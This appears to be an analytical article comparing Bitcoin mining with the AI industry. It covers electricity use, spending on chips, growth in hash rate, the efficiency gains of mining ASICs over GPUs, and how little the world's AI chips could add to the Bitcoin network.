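| Gartner: AI servers, 2026 | 20 | Forecast average use, without cooling |

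Van Rooyen (2026), in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?*, also concluded that AI's electricity use had caught up with Bitcoin's, but used the older Bitcoin figure of 138 TWh and said it had barely changed in years. If Cambridge's new estimate is right, Bitcoin's consumption rose by 38 per cent in 18 months, so AI caught up later than the old figure suggests.

The factor of 12,700 FLOP per hash would put the Bitcoin network at 1.36 × 10^25 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. Chips equivalent to 20 million H100s have a combined 8-bit rating of about 4 × 10^22 operations per second. Bitcoin would therefore appear to be 340 times as large as the AI industry, or nearly 700 times at 16 bits, even though the two used about the same amount of electricity.

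The electricity figures can show how much AI computing the miners' power could support. With Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5, a B300 rated at 1,400 watts needs 3.5 kilowatts at the site. Bitcoin's 21.7 gigawatts would therefore run 6.2 million B300s, equivalent to almost 16 million H100s, if the sites were suitable. That is nearly four-fifths of all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025.

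Electricity use is a poor measure of output, though, because two data centres that use the same amount may do very different amounts of work. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

### Money and chip production

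The two industries are much further apart in what they spend on chips. In October 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, shared a table that puts the cost of mining one bitcoin at $93,700, including $37,600 for hardware and $43,000 for electricity (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin's Chart Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Mining Electricity at 46%*, 2026). Miners receive about 164,000 new bitcoins a year, so they would spend about $6.2 billion a year on hardware and $7.1 billion on electricity. Spread over 190 TWh, the electricity bill is $37 per megawatt-hour, which is plausible for an industry that looks for cheap power.

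Miners probably can't afford that much new hardware at the moment. Belov (2026) reports in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* that the hashprice, normally the daily revenue from one petahash (10^15 hashes) per second, was below $20. At $20, a network running at 1.04 ZH/s earns $7.6 billion a year, barely more than the estimated electricity bill. Miners can spend more than they earn for a while, but only by using savings or outside money.

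Epoch AI estimates AI chip sales by type and price. Its entries for the third quarter of 2025 add up to $51 billion, or about $205 billion a year, which is 33 times the estimate for mining hardware. NVIDIA's accounts alone provide a firmer minimum. According to Epoch AI, the company had $111 billion in revenue from computing products in the nine months to October 2025, which is $148 billion a year, or 24 times the mining estimate.

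AI can use about as much electricity as mining and cost much more because it requires more spending on hardware for each dollar of electricity. Buterin's table gives the cost of running AI models on one GPU for a year as $19,900 for hardware and $1,260 for electricity, or about $16 of hardware per dollar of electricity, compared with 87 cents in mining. With equal electricity bills, AI companies would therefore spend 18 times as much on hardware as miners. The higher ratio of 33 makes sense for an industry that is buying chips to expand as well as to replace old ones.

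Spending is a guide to which industry can outbid the other for a factory's capacity. It is a weaker guide to how many chips each one gets, because NVIDIA's prices include a large profit, while Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers. The area of silicon each industry buys would be a better measure of production, but the large chip manufacturers don't publish separate figures for mining. The spending gap suggests that miners take a small share of production compared with AI, but it doesn't show how small.

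### How fast hardware can grow

Bitcoin's early history shows how quickly people can add hardware when it pays. In early 2010 the network computed about 10 million hashes per second, mostly on ordinary processors. A little over a year later it had reached 810 billion, a rise that mrb described as a doubling every 27 days. Later growth was much less regular.

| Period | Hash rate | Approximate doubling time |
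|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 to early 2011 | 10 MH/s to 810 GH/s | 27 days |
| May 2011 to June 2012 | 4 to 11 TH/s | 9 months |
| May to November 2013 | 82 to 5,000 TH/s | 1 month |
| December 2014 to January 2016 | 310 to 1,000 PH/s | 8 months |
| January 2016 to November 2026 | 1 to 1,040 EH/s | 13 months |

(MH, GH, TH and PH stand for a million, a billion, a trillion and a thousand trillion hashes. The figures for May 2011 and June 2012 come from comments under mrb's post, and the one for December 2014 from grarpamp (2014), in *Bitcoin networks surpasses 2^80 hashes per week*.)

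Both bursts came when miners switched to a better kind of chip. In 2010 they switched to graphics cards, which shops already sold to gamers, so miners needed only new software. In 2013 they switched to ASICs. By 2014 some machines exceeded 1 TH/s, so fewer than a dozen could have matched the entire network of June 2012. Even a small production run therefore greatly increased the network's hash rate. After each switch, miners had to buy more chips or wait for better ones, and growth slowed.

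AI companies moved to GPUs years ago, so mining's slower periods are the better comparison. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new AI chips is doubling about every nine months. Expanding AI computing also takes far more money. Miners in 2012 could have matched the network with about 20,000 gaming cards, whereas doubling AI chip purchases from their 2025 level would cost another $200 billion a year.

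AI chips also depend on parts that mining chips don't need. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips, to last at least until the end of 2027. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, among the bottlenecks for new data centres, alongside grid connections, transformers and gas turbines. Large training sites also need fast networks.

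Individual suppliers can still grow very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. It shipped about 65 per cent more chips, and the chips were also more powerful. But one company can get more memory and packaging by outbidding another, which the industry as a whole can't do. Mining's monthly doublings happened when a much better chip was easy to make or already on sale, so they are a poor basis for predicting the supply of AI chips.

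### What specialisation gains

Mining also provides an unusually clean measurement of how much more energy-efficient a specialised chip can be, because a GPU and a mining ASIC can run the same task. The RTX 4090 gaming card can compute about 10.9 billion mining hashes per second and has a power rating of 450 watts, which works out to 24 million hashes per joule. The S21 XP, a mining ASIC machine, computes 74 billion hashes per joule, about 3,000 times as many.

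Some of that gain could come from better manufacturing, since the S21 XP is newer. But the gain was similar with older hardware. The AMD Radeon HD 7970 of 2012 computed 2.2 million hashes per joule, and a mining machine announced for late 2013 was supposed to compute 2.9 billion, about 1,300 times as many. So most of the gain was available almost as soon as companies built ASICs.

The RTX 4090 uses about 41,000 picojoules per hash, or 9.5 picojoules for each of the hash's 4,336 word operations. In the 2014 table of energy costs, a 32-bit addition takes only 0.1 picojoules, even with the technology of the time. Most of the remaining energy goes to fetching instructions and moving words between the card's circuits and its storage. A mining ASIC needs no instructions, because each result travels along a fixed wire to the circuit that uses it next.

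Designers of AI chips can't repeat this gain, because GPUs already have specialised circuits for matrix products and so have much less overhead left to remove. One instruction starts many multiply-adds, so the energy used to fetch it is spread across them. An H100 at its rated 16-bit speed uses about 1.4 picojoules per multiply-add, less than the 2 picojoules that the 2014 table gives for the arithmetic alone.

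The ratings in Epoch AI's database support this. Google's TPU v7, a chip designed for neural networks, performs about a third more 8-bit operations per joule than NVIDIA's B300. Amazon's Trainium2, another specialised AI chip, performs about a quarter fewer than the B300. These are maximum ratings, so the order could change on real workloads, but both differences are far smaller than a factor of 3,000.

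A chip hard-wired for one neural network, like those Taalas makes, could save more, but its owner would have to replace it to run a better model. Bitcoin mining chips haven't had this problem because Bitcoin has used the same hash function since 2009.

### How much the world's AI chips could mine

A related question is how much the world's AI chips would add to Bitcoin's hash rate if their owners all started mining. Suppose that each of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could mine as fast as an RTX 4090. Then:

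- 20 × 10^6 × 10.9 × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^17 hashes per second, or 0.22 EH/s
- 0.22 ÷ 1,040 ≈ 0.02 per cent of the network's hash rate in late November 2026

About 800 S21 XP machines could do the same, using 3 megawatts. The AI chips and their sites would need up to 30 gigawatts.

The assumption probably overstates how fast these chips can hash. An H100 has about as many processors as an RTX 4090 but runs at a lower clock speed, and newer chips count as several H100s mainly because of their matrix circuits, which are of little use for hashing. The stock of chips has grown since 2025, but with 55 million H100-equivalents, a rough projection for the end of 2026, the share would be only 0.06 per cent. Even if every chip could hash ten times as fast as assumed, the share would stay below 1 per cent.

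In 2013, The Genesis Block converted supercomputer speeds to hash rates by dividing them by 12,700. Doing the same with the AI chips' rated speed at 8-bit precision gives 3.1 EH/s, 14 times the estimate above. Using their 16-bit rating halves the result, although the chips would mine at the same speed either way.

The question of how fast GPUs can mine has a definite answer because mining is a task they can perform. Anyone can run a mining program on a GPU and count the hashes, and each hash has the same chance of winning a block as one from an ASIC. Better software would raise the count somewhat, so the answer isn't exact, but further tests could settle how fast the chips can hash.

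No test could settle how many FLOP/s a hash rate is worth, because a figure in FLOP/s doesn't name a task.

An AI company would have no financial reason to mine. At a hashprice of $20, an RTX 4090 would earn about 0.02 cents a day and use 43 cents' worth of electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour.

### Brute-force search

A hash rate directly measures how fast the network can try candidates against Bitcoin's double SHA-256. Cryptographers care about such numbers because an attacker can defeat some systems by brute force, trying possibilities until one works.

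In December 2014, participants on a cryptography mailing list estimated how many hashes the network computed in a week. One suggested more than 2^80, but the calculation assumed a block every minute. Another corrected the interval to 625 seconds but left the length of the week in minutes, and got 2^71. Grarpamp started from the published rate of 310 PH/s and got slightly more than 2^77. Redoing the correction with both times in seconds also gives 2^77. They disagreed because of arithmetic errors, which anyone could find because everyone was counting the same thing.

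The network now computes 1.04 ZH/s, or about 2^89 hashes a week. It would perform 2^80 trials in 19 minutes, compared with about 45 days in 2014. A system that an attacker can break with 2^80 simple trials is therefore no longer safe from an opponent with a comparable budget for specialised chips. The network would need about 10 billion years to perform 2^128 trials.

Existing miners couldn't carry out most such attacks. Their chips try nonces in block headers, so they can't test passwords or encryption keys, even in systems that use SHA-256. Some attacks also need a lot of storage, which mining chips lack. Grarpamp suggested instead estimating what an opponent could build with the same money and electricity, using chips designed for the system under attack.

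Bitcoin itself is the exception, since existing mining machines are already suited to attacking it. Someone who controls more than half of the hash rate can eventually overtake everyone else's chain of blocks and reverse their own recent payments. An attacker starting with no hash rate would have to add more than 1.04 ZH/s, and all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would supply about a five-thousandth of that.
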